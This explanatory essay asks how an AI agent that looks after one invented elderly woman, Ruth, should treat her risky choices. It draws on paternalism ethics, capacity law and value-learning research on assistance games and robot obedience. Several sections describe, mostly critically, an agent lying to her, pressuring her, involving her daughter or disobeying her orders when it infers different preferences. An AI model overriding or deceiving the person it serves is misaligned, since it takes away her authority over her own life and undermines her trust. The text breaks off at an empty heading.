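# How an AI agent responsible for one person's welfare should treat that person's choices

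## An agent that looks after one person: the problem and its terms

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps by taking in information, deciding what to do next, and acting with whatever tools it has. Such an agent could look after a single person. Someone gives it a purpose, such as keeping that person healthy, along with the means to watch and to act, and it carries on day after day without waiting for instructions. Sooner or later the person will choose something that conflicts with the purpose, such as refusing a pill or climbing a ladder. The agent then has to choose a response, which may be to stay quiet.

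Doctors, relatives and governments faced this problem long before machines did, and philosophers discuss it under the heading of paternalism. AI researchers come to it through value learning, which tries to have a machine infer what a person wants from what they say and do. The two literatures have begun to overlap. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They also warn that such a system can become paternalistic if it treats well-being as a single quantity to maximise, and they want users to keep deciding which goals it pursues. That leaves a difficulty, because a person may still make choices that conflict with a goal they have settled on.

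Restricting the problem to one person makes it smaller. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call the arrangement of one human stakeholder and one AI system single/single delegation, and observe that much of the technical work on AI safety up to then had concentrated on it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, explains that an agent serving several people needs principles for trading one person's claims against another's and for settling whose interests count. An agent serving one person needs neither, but it still faces a question that Gabriel asks about this case: should the agent do what I intend, or what is good for me? Philosophers would call this a conflict between a person's welfare, which is how well their life goes for them, and their autonomy, which is their authority and ability to run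 that life by their own judgement.

### Ruth

Ruth, an invented example, is 72, lives alone and has an arthritic knee. Her agent reads her watch and her pill dispenser, sends her messages, and can call her daughter or her doctor. The purpose she signed for it is "keep me well enough to go on living in my own home." That purpose and those powers make up the agent's mandate. Every day Ruth walks a hill path in pain she rates 6 out of 10, and she skips the painkiller that would ease it because it makes her drowsy. The walk raises her yearly chance of a serious fall from 5% to 10%. If those figures held steady for five years, her chance of at least one serious fall would be about 23% without the walk and 41% with it.

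The agent cannot bar the door, but it can remind her about the pill, show her the fall figures or suggest a flatter route. It can also tell her daughter or her doctor what she is doing, which is called escalation. Its strongest option is to override her, which means acting against her present choice or refusing to carry it out.

Ruth's mandate does not settle which of these the agent should do. A serious fall could leave her unable to live at home, so the walk threatens the mandate's purpose. But "well enough" is vague, and Ruth might not consider herself well if she gave up the hill. Other people also have a stake. Her daughter would bear some of the burden of a fall, and Critch and Krueger expect outsiders to seek a share in the control of any powerful system. In a sense, the Ruth who signed the mandate and the Ruth now lacing her boots are also two different people.

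### Welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for a person, as distinct from what is good for others or morally admirable. Roger Crisp writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* that health may be part of well-being but is not plausibly all of it. An agent could therefore keep Ruth healthy while making her life worse. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces the standard three-way division of theories of well-being to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

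According to hedonism, a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it holds. Jeremy Bentham measured both by how intense they are and how long they last. His method would weigh Ruth's enjoyment of the hill against the ache in her knee plus the suffering a fall might cause, multiplied by the probability of a fall. If her enjoyment is greater, the walk is good for her. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life without their knowing that none of it was real. If experience were all that mattered, a painless and perfectly convincing illusion of the hill would be better for Ruth than the hill. Many people would refuse the machine. Crisp thinks philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly because of this objection, since a hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure from activities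 when they value them for something besides pleasure, so the intuition against the machine may itself increase their pleasure.

Desire theories measure welfare by how far people get what they want. Ruth wants to take her walk and to stay in her home, but the walk could cause a fall that forces her to leave, so the theory needs a way to rank these desires. Crisp considers several. If only present desires counted, a boy who holds a gun to his own head to spite his mother would do best to pull the trigger. Counting desires over a whole life, and giving priority to those about its overall shape, avoids that result. But people can rank their desires badly through ignorance, so another version counts what they would want if they knew all the facts. For Ruth, the question is then whether she would still want to walk after taking in the fall figures. Even a fully informed person could want something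 pointless. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician whose overriding wish is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and philosophers disagree about whether that life would be good for her.

On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people for reasons other than the pleasure they give or the desires they satisfy. The lists usually include friendship and knowledge, and many would include health. Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for Ruth even if she neither enjoys it nor wants it. One reply is to count an item only when the person enjoys or wants it. A list may also include autonomy. If it does, Ruth loses some welfare each time the agent overrides her choice, so even an agent that cared only about her welfare would have a reason to let her walk.

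None of these theories justifies interference. Crisp points out that someone could hold a very demanding view of the good life and still think that no one may impose it. An agent might be correct that Ruth would be better off on the flat and still have no right to do anything about it.

### Autonomy, capacity and paternalism

John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes autonomy as self-government that requires competence and authenticity. Competence covers the ability to reason and to control oneself, without serious self-deception. Authenticity means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own. Christman distinguishes autonomy from freedom, the ability to act without constraint, and an agent could damage one without damaging the other. If Ruth's agent persuaded her daughter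 to take away Ruth's walking boots, Ruth would lose some freedom, but her wish to walk would be as much her own as before. If the agent instead sent Ruth frightening messages until she no longer wanted to walk, she would lose some autonomy even though nobody had stopped her from doing anything.

Decision-making capacity is a narrower idea that doctors and courts use to settle whether a person may take a particular decision. Under the UK's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, others must presume that a person has capacity. A person lacks it only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate a decision. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to.

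The test applies to one decision at one time. According to the entry *Decision-Making Capacity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medicines can remove capacity for a few hours by making people drowsy or confused, even if they can decide perfectly well at other times. The painkiller that Ruth's agent might want her to take is the thing most likely to cloud her judgement, and she is not taking it when she makes her choices.

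Ruth has capacity to decide about the walk if she can describe the risk, accept that it applies to her and explain why she would rather go. Theorists call the second ability appreciation, and a person can lack it while having the other two. The entry on capacity describes a woman with gangrenous feet who could repeat her surgeons' warning but talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. If Ruth recited the 10% figure and added that she is not the sort of person who falls, her agent would have a reason to ask more, but not proof that she lacks capacity. Some theorists also require greater ability when a choice is riskier, so a patient might be competent to accept a safe treatment but not to refuse it. Critics reply that a person's abilities don't diminish because the choice is more dangerous. Capacity also doesn't guarantee autonomy, since Ruth could pass every part of the test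 and still be acting on a fear caused by her agent's messages.

Paternalism, in the everyday sense, is interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions: the act interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever interferes does so only because they believe it will do the person good. Lying can meet the first condition, so an agent with no control over Ruth's front door could still treat her paternalistically by falsely telling her the path had closed. A reminder about the pill takes no option away. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein classes reminders and warnings as nudges, which change how a choice looks to people without forbidding anything. The consent condition is harder to apply. If Ruth's signature on the mandate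 counts as consent to later interference, calling her daughter today over Ruth's objection might not be paternalism on Dworkin's conditions.

Soft and hard paternalists disagree about when such interference is justified. Dworkin illustrates this with an example from John Stuart Mill, in which a man who speaks only Japanese is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage and, if he does, let him go on, even to his death. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. On the soft view, as Arneson (1998) states it in *Paternalism*, interference can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. If rain had washed out part of Ruth's path overnight, a soft paternalist could approve of stopping her until she had been told. Once she knows the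 state of the path and her own chance of falling, the soft paternalist has no further ground for interfering. A hard paternalist may still think a doubled risk of a serious fall justifies stopping her.

Dworkin also separates weak paternalism, which corrects the means people choose for reaching their own ends, from strong paternalism, which corrects the ends. Ruth's case is hard to classify. The walk looks like a poor means to the end she signed, which was staying in her home. But the walk may be part of why she wants to stay there, and then stopping her would replace her end with someone else's.

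### How a machine models what a person wants

Researchers in value learning represent a person's wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. Designers can seldom write a good one by hand. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, therefore treat human behaviour as evidence from which a machine can work the scores out. Almost any act will serve, including switching the machine off, so long as the machine can see it as a choice among options. The machine also needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on their rewards. The usual one is that people are noisily rational: they tend to pick the better option, and they slip more often when the options are close. In symbols,

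$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where *P(c)* is the probability that the person picks option *c*, *r(c)* is the reward of that option, and the sum runs over every option the person has, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best option. Suppose the walk is worth one unit more to Ruth than an afternoon indoors. With β at 1 she would go on 73% of days, and with β at 3 on 95%. For rewards that run from 0 to 1, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) suggests values between about 3 and 7, to represent people who err between 5% and 0.1% of the time.

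The machine runs the formula backwards. It starts with several candidate reward functions, checks how probable each one makes the behaviour it has observed, and shifts its confidence to match. Say Ruth's agent begins undecided between two. On one, the walk is worth a unit more to her than staying in; on the other it is worth a unit less, and her walks are mistakes. With β at 1, every walk multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7, and after a week of daily walks they stand at roughly 1,100 to 1. With β at 0.1, the same week brings them only to 2 to 1, and the agent still gives a one-in-three chance to the idea that Ruth has been wrong every day. (The sum treats seven walks as seven fresh decisions. A habit may be closer to one decision repeated, which would make both figures too confident.)

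So a great deal depends on β, which designers commonly fix in advance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models on human preferences, describes the standard practice as using a single constant for how noisy all the feedback is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is especially damaging, because the machine then mistakes people's slips for their wishes, and that estimating β from behaviour avoids this damage. In Ruth's case, setting β too low is also a worry, because the agent would then mistake a settled wish for a slip.

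Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal assumption about a person who, on average, settles for an option close to the best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the formula is useful but holds that accurate inference needs richer models of people's limited rationality. The formula treats forgetfulness, fear and haste as the same noise. It also leaves out autonomy. When Ruth chooses the walk, her choice only raises the agent's estimate of what the walk is worth to her. The agent gives no weight to her right to decide unless the reward function itself rewards leaving the decision to her.

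### Five views of what the agent should do

One view is that the agent should follow Ruth's choices as long as she has capacity and knows the facts. This view has roots in Mill's argument that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them. A second view is that the agent should act on the preferences behind her choices, treating her conduct and her orders as evidence and departing from an order when the evidence suggests she wants something else. A third, hard paternalism, is that it should promote her good even against her wishes, at least when enough is at stake. A fourth is that it should protect her power to choose by keeping a wide range of futures within her reach, whatever she turns out to want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* is a mathematical proposal along these lines. A fifth is that it should weigh her autonomy against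 her welfare by a stated rule, and override her only when the harm it expects to prevent is large enough to justify the interference.

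## Following the person's own choices

If Ruth has capacity and knows the facts, her decision to walk settles the matter. Her agent may talk to her about the hill, but it may not bypass her decision. Some defend this position by arguing that Ruth knows her own life better than anyone who might overrule her. Others argue that her life is hers to run, however much or little she knows. The difference matters more for an AI agent than for a worried neighbour, because the agent may come to know a great deal about her, which could weaken the first argument.

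### The argument from knowledge

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for leaving people to make their own choices in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that nobody has as strong an interest in a person's well-being as that person does, except perhaps someone deeply attached to them, and that nobody else knows as much about their feelings and circumstances. Other people have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or may be true but not fit the case, because they see it only from outside. Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct was that the public, when it interferes, will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

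Mill was thinking of majorities that outlaw what they dislike, such as the Puritans who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre. Ruth's agent has no distaste for hill walking. But if it took its 10% figure from records of other people's falls, that figure is what Mill called a general presumption. It might be accurate for most women of 72 with a bad knee but wrong for one who has walked the same path for forty years.

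The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about markets, that planners cannot collect the knowledge of local circumstances that people use when they choose. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Brave New Nudge* (2026) stresses a further part of his argument, that people create much of this knowledge by making choices and living with the results. Ruth learned how much the hill matters to her by climbing it on bad days as well as good ones, and no one could have looked that up beforehand.

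The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, lists what a person should consider before taking a risk: how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely the risk is to achieve the goal, how much the goal matters to them, and whether there is a safer way to reach it. An agent might well estimate the likelihood of harm better than Ruth can, but it is badly placed to judge how much the goal matters to her, which Feinberg calls the intimately personal factor. His example is a heart patient who risks a fatal attack by continuing to work hard at a career, instead of living longer and doing little. Feinberg thinks that choice can be perfectly reasonable.

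Some arithmetic shows how far the agent can get. The walk adds 5 percentage points a year to Ruth's chance of a serious fall, and she takes it 365 times. Let *v* be what one walk is worth to her, net of the ache in her knee and compared with whatever she would do instead, and let *F* be what a serious fall would cost her. The walks are worth the risk when

$$365\,v > 0.05\,F, \quad \text{or} \quad F < 7{,}300\,v.$$

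So the hill is a bad choice only if a serious fall would be worse for Ruth than losing 20 years of daily walks. It might be, since a fall could end her walking for good and make her lose the house as well. The agent can calculate the 7,300 itself, but it needs Ruth to tell it about *v* and *F*.

This argument protects Ruth only while she knows more than the agent about what matters to the decision. Richard Arneson reports in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) that Feinberg read Mill's basic principle as maximising utility, and his opposition to paternalism as a strategy for achieving that. A different strategy might serve that principle better when the adviser is better informed.

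### The argument from ownership

Feinberg defended a firmer principle in his later book *Harm to Self*. In a passage that Arneson quotes, he writes that the life a person endangers by rashness "belongs to him and to no one else." For that reason alone, Feinberg argues, the person must be the one to decide what to do with it, for better or worse, wherever the interests of others are not directly involved. He compares this personal sovereignty to a nation's. As Arneson points out, a country's sovereignty includes the right to mismanage its own affairs, so its neighbours may not send in troops to correct a foolish economic policy.

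Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, they object that taking a decision away from an adult, however mistaken the adult may be, treats that person merely as a means to their own good.

If Ruth's agent could predict which of her choices she would later regret, and was right nine times in ten, the argument from knowledge would give those choices little protection. But the argument from ownership would protect them as much as before, even against her own later opinion. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's principles, the young smoker is the rightful caretaker of their older self's interests. Ruth may therefore take a risk at 72 that she will regret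 at 77, and the agent will sometimes follow an order that she later considers a mistake.

Arneson thinks a person's right to run their own life should not be absolute, because the interference may be slight and the good at stake enormous. Feinberg was arguing only about what the state may make a crime, and he accepted that a government could tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Applying his principle to an assistant that sends messages therefore needs further argument, though Arneson notes that a right to run one's own life would naturally restrict private individuals as well as governments.

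Neither argument gives Ruth authority over matters that concern other people. Mill accepted that someone who harms himself may also seriously affect those close to him, but he thought others could step in only when the conduct breaches a definite duty to a particular person or carries a definite risk of damage to someone else. If Ruth had promised to look after her grandson on Tuesday afternoons and went up the hill instead, her daughter would have a complaint about the broken promise. Her daughter's worry about a possible fall is a reason for her to speak to Ruth and for Ruth to listen, but it does not give her or the agent a right to stop the walk.

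### The dignity of risk

People who work in disability care say that overprotection takes away a person's "dignity of risk." *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the standard term of its day, describes a study tour of services for people with intellectual disabilities in Sweden and Denmark. Robert Perske, who directed an association for people with these disabilities in Omaha, had seen American institutions remove almost all risk from their residents' lives by restricting their work and relationships, and even through the design of their buildings.

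The Scandinavian services were deliberately putting some risk back into the lives of people with disabilities. To become a full member of one Stockholm youth club, a person with an intellectual disability first had to learn to travel alone from home to a clubroom in the city centre. On a day out at an amusement park, the leaders might arrange to be "called away" and leave the members to manage by themselves. In the workshops, Perske saw people operating punch presses that could crush a hand, and a foreman who had taught deaf workers to watch their lathes for signs that a part was about to break.

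Perske argues that denying people ordinary risks damages their sense of dignity, stunts their development and makes others think less of them. He describes two teenagers with intellectual disabilities who needed official permission to join the search for a boy lost in freezing woods, and who then found him. The staff realised afterwards that 75 other teenagers in the institution could have helped. Feinberg similarly warns that adults who are treated as children will in time become like children.

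This argument includes how protecting a person can affect the way others see them, which the arguments from knowledge and ownership leave out. If Ruth's agent rang her daughter after every walk, her daughter might start to think of her as someone who needs watching, and Ruth might come to agree. The argument also covers people whose judgement is limited, so it would still apply to Ruth if she failed a capacity test.

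Perske's evidence comes from observations on one tour, with no count of injuries and no comparison with more protective services. He wanted each person to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk, in proportion to what they could manage. His essay gives no method for deciding whether a hill path that doubles the chance of a serious fall is a prudent share for Ruth.

### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein's recent work tests the argument from knowledge most directly. He set out the idea of a "choice engine" in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed it in *Brave New World* (2024), a working paper that he published in a law journal in 2025. A choice engine takes information about a person and what they want, and returns a recommendation or a short list. For example, someone might ask it for a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours.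 A choice engine that only presents a menu is not paternalistic. One that asks "are you sure?" or demands extra clicks is moderately paternalistic, and one that blocks options it rates as bad for the person is highly paternalistic.

Sunstein wants these tools to reduce internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves. A buyer creates one by rejecting a car that costs $800 more than its rival but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years, only because the savings are far off. Sunstein blames much of this on present bias, which he defines as indifference to one's own future welfare that no reasonable discount rate can explain. He cites a large study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more upfront to save a dollar in future fuel costs. He also cites studies in which buyers paid close attention to fuel economy, and he cautions that anyone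 who alleges present bias has to demonstrate it.

Ruth's walk could involve an internality, because she enjoys the hill today but would have to live with a broken hip later. But Sunstein allows people to discount the future because they might not live to see it. Ruth is 72 and has an arthritic knee, so she might also lose the ability to climb within a few years even if she never falls. Choosing to enjoy the hill while she still can could be sound reasoning. An agent that saw only the walk and the fall figures could not tell this reasoning from present bias.

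In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein emphasises that Mill and Hayek both rest freedom of choice largely on what the chooser knows. He argues that AI can make up for people's ignorance and bias while leaving them free to choose. That considerably weakens the argument from knowledge. Ruth's agent may already estimate her risk of falling better than she can, and after some years of data from her watch, it may also predict better than she can which days will leave her cheerful. Anyone who defended her choices only on the ground that she knows best would then have to defer to the agent, first on the facts and later on her moods. Sunstein still favours a high degree of freedom over having AI take over, because people care about different things, but he treats this as a presumption that large internalities (harms people do to their future selves) could overcome.

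The Cosmos Institute replies that a choice engine can do harm without forcing anyone. It cites a passage in which Mill compares the mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. Someone who accepts an engine's choice of car may get a better car, but she has not weighed the options herself. Doing this once matters little, but after ten years she may no longer have the judgement to refuse recommendations sensibly, though she is still free to refuse them. A second objection is that Sunstein wants the engine to steer people towards what they would choose with good information and no bias, which leaves the engine to decide whether a taste for today's pleasure is a bias or a value. If Ruth's agent classed her love of the hill as a bias and persuaded her, it could later cite her agreement as proof that it had been right. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*,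 a review of one of Sunstein's books, describes a similar tension between his behavioural economics and his support for Mill's idea that people should experiment with ways of living.

The evidence that relying on a choice engine weakens judgement is indirect. The Cosmos Institute's essay cites Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams they took without it. Learning school material is different from deciding how to live, and the essay gives no example of a person whose judgement declined because of a choice engine. People also take advice from doctors and friends all their lives without losing the ability to choose, and someone who lets a machine pick her fridge may have more attention left for decisions she cares about. The objection is strongest when the machine weighs the options for the person.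 If Ruth's agent labels the flat route "best for you", it has already decided how much the hill matters to her, which she could decide for herself if it gave her the fall figures for both routes.

### What the agent may still do

An agent can leave the choice to Ruth and still help her make it. Mill thought people owe one another help in telling better from worse, and that others may offer a person advice and even press it on him, so long as he remains the final judge. An agent that knew the fall figures and kept quiet would be withholding information she needs to judge.

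So the agent should inform her. "Your risk doubles" and "five more falls a year among a hundred people like you" describe the same facts but may leave very different impressions, so the agent should give her both. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue that some steering is unavoidable, because any arrangement of options makes some more likely to be chosen. That is true of a list of walking routes, but Ruth can tell the agent how to order it.

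The agent may also warn Ruth plainly that it thinks the walk could lead to her losing the house. One warning is enough while the facts stay the same, because the agent knows she has heard it, and repeating it would pressure her without telling her anything new. Mill set no limit on warnings, and Feinberg wanted the state to remind smokers constantly so that none could escape the medical facts, but a public campaign addresses strangers, some of whom have not heard the message. Sunstein also reports some discouraging evidence about blunt messages. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on the people they are meant to help. In another study, the average participant would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. If the path ices over or the watch records a stumble, the agent has something new to tell Ruth and can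 warn her again.

The agent can also ask what she gets from the hill that she wouldn't get from the park, and whether there is a level of risk at which she would stop. Her answers give the agent information it can't work out itself and show whether she accepts that the risk applies to her. The agent can then suggest changes that would let her keep walking the hill, such as using walking poles, taking the flat route on wet days, or asking her doctor about a painkiller that wouldn't make her drowsy.

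The agent may not lie to Ruth, frighten her or recruit her daughter to put pressure on her. Refusing to help is less straightforward. Mill lets a friend who disapproves of someone's habits keep their distance, because the friend has their own life to run. An agent whose whole job is to look after Ruth has no comparable reason, so if it refused to book her a taxi to the foot of the hill, it would be using her dependence on it to steer her. Mill also expected compulsion to backfire, because independent people tend to do the opposite of what they are forced to do. Ruth could leave her watch in a drawer, and then the agent would not know if she fell.

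### When a choice is not fully voluntary

All of this assumes that the choice is really Ruth's, which Feinberg treats as a matter of degree. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and acts without coercion or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, a clouded mind or defective reasoning make it less voluntary, and most choices are only partly voluntary. Like other soft paternalists, he would let others prevent a dangerous choice that is substantially non-voluntary, because he thinks such a choice is as foreign to the person as one somebody else made for them.

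Feinberg applies the test to a patient, Roe, who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe wrongly believes the drug is harmless, the state may back the doctor's refusal, because Roe does not mean to take a harmful drug. If Roe wants the drug because it will harm him, the request is so strange that others may presume something is wrong. Roe can rebut the presumption by convincing an impartial panel that he is calm and competent. If Roe knows about the harm and thinks the pleasure is worth it, Feinberg would generally let him have the drug. The exception is a trade-off so bad that it revives the presumption, such as an hour's mild euphoria followed by an agonising death. The panel should judge only whether the choice is Roe's own, not whether it is wise.

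Ruth most resembles the patient who accepts a risk for the sake of pleasure, but she could come to resemble the others. If she had read that daily climbing makes bones unbreakable, the agent could correct her, first asking her to wait if she were already at the door. Feinberg presumes that a layperson who disputes a medical fact with a doctor is mistaken, and a similar presumption would favour the agent over Ruth. But if she heard the 10% figure and replied that she knows the path and the figure doesn't apply to her, she might be misinformed, or she might be correcting a general estimate with local knowledge. An agent that treated every disagreement with its estimates as ignorance could judge most of her choices involuntary.

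Suppose Ruth sets off up the hill on a dark, icy evening after a furious row with her daughter. Feinberg's test allows a delay, since anger can prevent a person from thinking clearly. The agent might ask her to wait ten minutes, and ring a neighbour if she would not answer. If she still wanted to go once she was calm, the agent would have to stop delaying her. Arneson objects that some people are impetuous by character and approve of being so. If Ruth has walked off her temper for fifty years, a sudden walk in the dark may be more typical of her than a carefully considered one.

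Failing capacity is harder because waiting doesn't cure it. Suppose that at 78 Ruth begins to lose her way home and cannot remember from one day to the next what the agent has told her about falls. Feinberg's test then permits interference with her dangerous choices but not her safe ones. He would let even a drunk person walk home along a safe street. The agent is now justified in calling her doctor. The doctor should assess her capacity instead of the agent, because an agent instructed to keep her well has a stake in finding her incapable. Perske's argument still applies, so the agent should look for a walk she can manage before anyone stops her from walking altogether.

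Arneson reports that in *Harm to Self*, Feinberg replaced full voluntariness with "voluntary enough", a standard that rises with the size and irreversibility of the harm. This is sensible for a hurried choice about something that can't be undone. But it also lets an agent examine a choice more closely the more it fears the outcome, and few people could show that a decision was free of habit, mood and error. Arneson thinks the test puts too much weight on a single threshold. Others may stop a person for their own good if the choice falls just short of it, but not if the choice just meets it, even if the person is heading for disaster. Some critics would let people make even careless choices undisturbed, while hard paternalists would sometimes stop careful ones, but both doubt that a small difference in voluntariness can matter so much.

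A defender of Ruth's choices can keep the test from expanding by limiting what the agent may do when it doubts a choice. The agent may ask questions and delay, but it may do nothing more until someone else has found that Ruth can't make the decision.

### What this means for Ruth

While Ruth has capacity and knows the facts, the agent should let her go on the walk. It should have one proper conversation with her about the fall figures, her reasons and the alternatives, then not raise the subject again until something changes. It should not call her daughter if Ruth objects, and it should tell her doctor about the walk only if she agrees or shows real signs of losing capacity. The agent should not nag her about the painkiller, since it knows her reason for skipping it.

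Her mandate doesn't change this. On this view, the agent learns from it what Ruth wants help with but gains no authority over her. She might have meant it to bind her later self, as some psychiatric patients do with advance instructions, but she would have had to say so.

If she falls, the agent should call an ambulance. It should not treat the fall as proof that she chose badly, because she accepted a one-in-ten chance of falling each year, and some people who accept that chance will fall. The fall is still new information, so the agent could bring up the hill again once she has recovered.

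## Acting on the preferences behind the choices

Ruth asks her agent to book a taxi to the clinic for Thursday, but her appointment is on Wednesday. An agent that follows her choices would mention the clash and then book the day she named. On the value-learning view, her request is only evidence of what she wants, so the agent should book Wednesday if it can't reach her before the taxi firm closes.

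Few people would object to that, but the same reasoning applies to the hill. An agent built on this view lets Ruth walk because it estimates that she wants to. If its estimate changed, the agent would have a reason to interfere even if she were still giving the same order. Her freedom then depends on how accurately the agent can estimate her preferences, and on whether her behaviour contains enough information to distinguish what she wants from what she does by mistake.

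### Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and a machine searches for the behaviour that scores highest. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward function, as Ruth's agent did when it estimated from a week of walks how much she valued the hill.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in making a machine helpful through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. First, a robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. The paper instead gives the robot the fixed aim of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes that people act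 efficiently, as if nobody were learning from them, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

Their alternative is a two-player game, which researchers now often call an assistance game. At the start, the person knows how much she values each thing. The agent does not, though both know which values are possible and how likely each one is. At every step, both see the situation and choose an action. The person's reward function scores the result, and that score counts for both players, so she has a reason to teach the agent her values and it has a reason to learn them. The agent then uses what she did to revise its estimate of her values before the next step.

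In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot doesn't know how much she values each kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would learn that she prefers staples but not by how much, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

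Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions in each condition. The robot estimated the reward function better from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that headed straight for the highest reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games, which made it possible to solve larger ones and relax the assumption that the person is rational. In these solutions, too, the person teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

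Ruth might do the same. She might tell the agent never to mention the painkiller again because a firm instruction gets the message across, even though she wouldn't mind hearing about it once a year. An agent that took her literally would overestimate how much she dislikes the subject.

The game also fits Ruth less well because its human player knows from the start exactly what she values, and those values never change. Ruth learned how much the hill mattered to her by climbing it, and she may learn something different next year. On some questions she may have no settled preference for the agent to find.

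### When disobeying pays

An agent that estimates what someone wants will sometimes disagree with what she asks for. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study what happens then. In their model a person gives an order at each step, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The reward from an action *a* is a weighted sum of its features, which for Ruth might include exercise, pain and time outdoors:

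$$r(a) = \theta_1\phi_1(a) + \theta_2\phi_2(a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(a)$$

Here φ₁(*a*) is how much of the first feature the action has, θ₁ is the weight the person puts on that feature, and *d* is the number of features. She knows the weights, but the robot has to learn them from her orders. She is noisily rational.

Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the weights and takes whichever action scores best under them. They call the second robot's average extra reward the "autonomy advantage". They prove that this advantage is never negative if the robot models the person correctly and acts on the average of all the weights it considers possible, counting each by its probability. The robot hears the order before it acts and could always carry it out, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. The two robots behave identically only if the person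 never errs.

Suppose Ruth chooses each day between walking before lunch and walking after it, and the morning walk is worth one unit more to her. With β at 1, she asks for the morning on 73% of days. An agent that has learned her preference arranges a morning walk every day, which gains her one unit on the other 27% of days, or 0.27 units a day on average. With β at 3, she errs on only 5% of days, and the average gain falls to 0.05. An agent that infers preferences therefore helps most when the person errs often, but to gain Ruth the 0.27 units it must disobey her on more than one day in four. Milli and colleagues prove that as such an agent learns the true weights, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best ones.

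Their simulations show how this develops over time. Each run began with ten random weights, and at each step a simulated person chose among ten actions, each with ten random feature values. They set β to 2, which equals 0.5 on Ruth's scale because they divide by β where her formula multiplies by it. This describes someone who errs a good deal. The robot used maximum likelihood, adopting the weights that made the orders so far most probable. It did better than an obedient robot, and its advantage grew towards the maximum while its obedience fell. When the simulated person erred more, the robot learned more slowly, because her orders were poorer evidence, but it gained more in the end.

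Two properties of maximum likelihood suit a cautious designer. A robot that uses it follows the person's first order whenever some set of weights could make that order best, so it starts by giving her the benefit of the doubt. It also acts the same way if its designer has misjudged β, because a wrong β scales all the weights by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of actions.

A robot that starts with prior beliefs about the person loses that protection. Suppose Ruth's agent starts out thinking her walks are ten times as likely to be mistakes as to be what she prefers. After seven walks, with β at 1, it would think they were about 110 times as likely to be what she prefers. With β at 0.1, it would still think they were about 5 times as likely to be mistakes. So after the same week of walks, it would leave her alone if β were 1 and interfere if β were 0.1.

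### Features the agent leaves out

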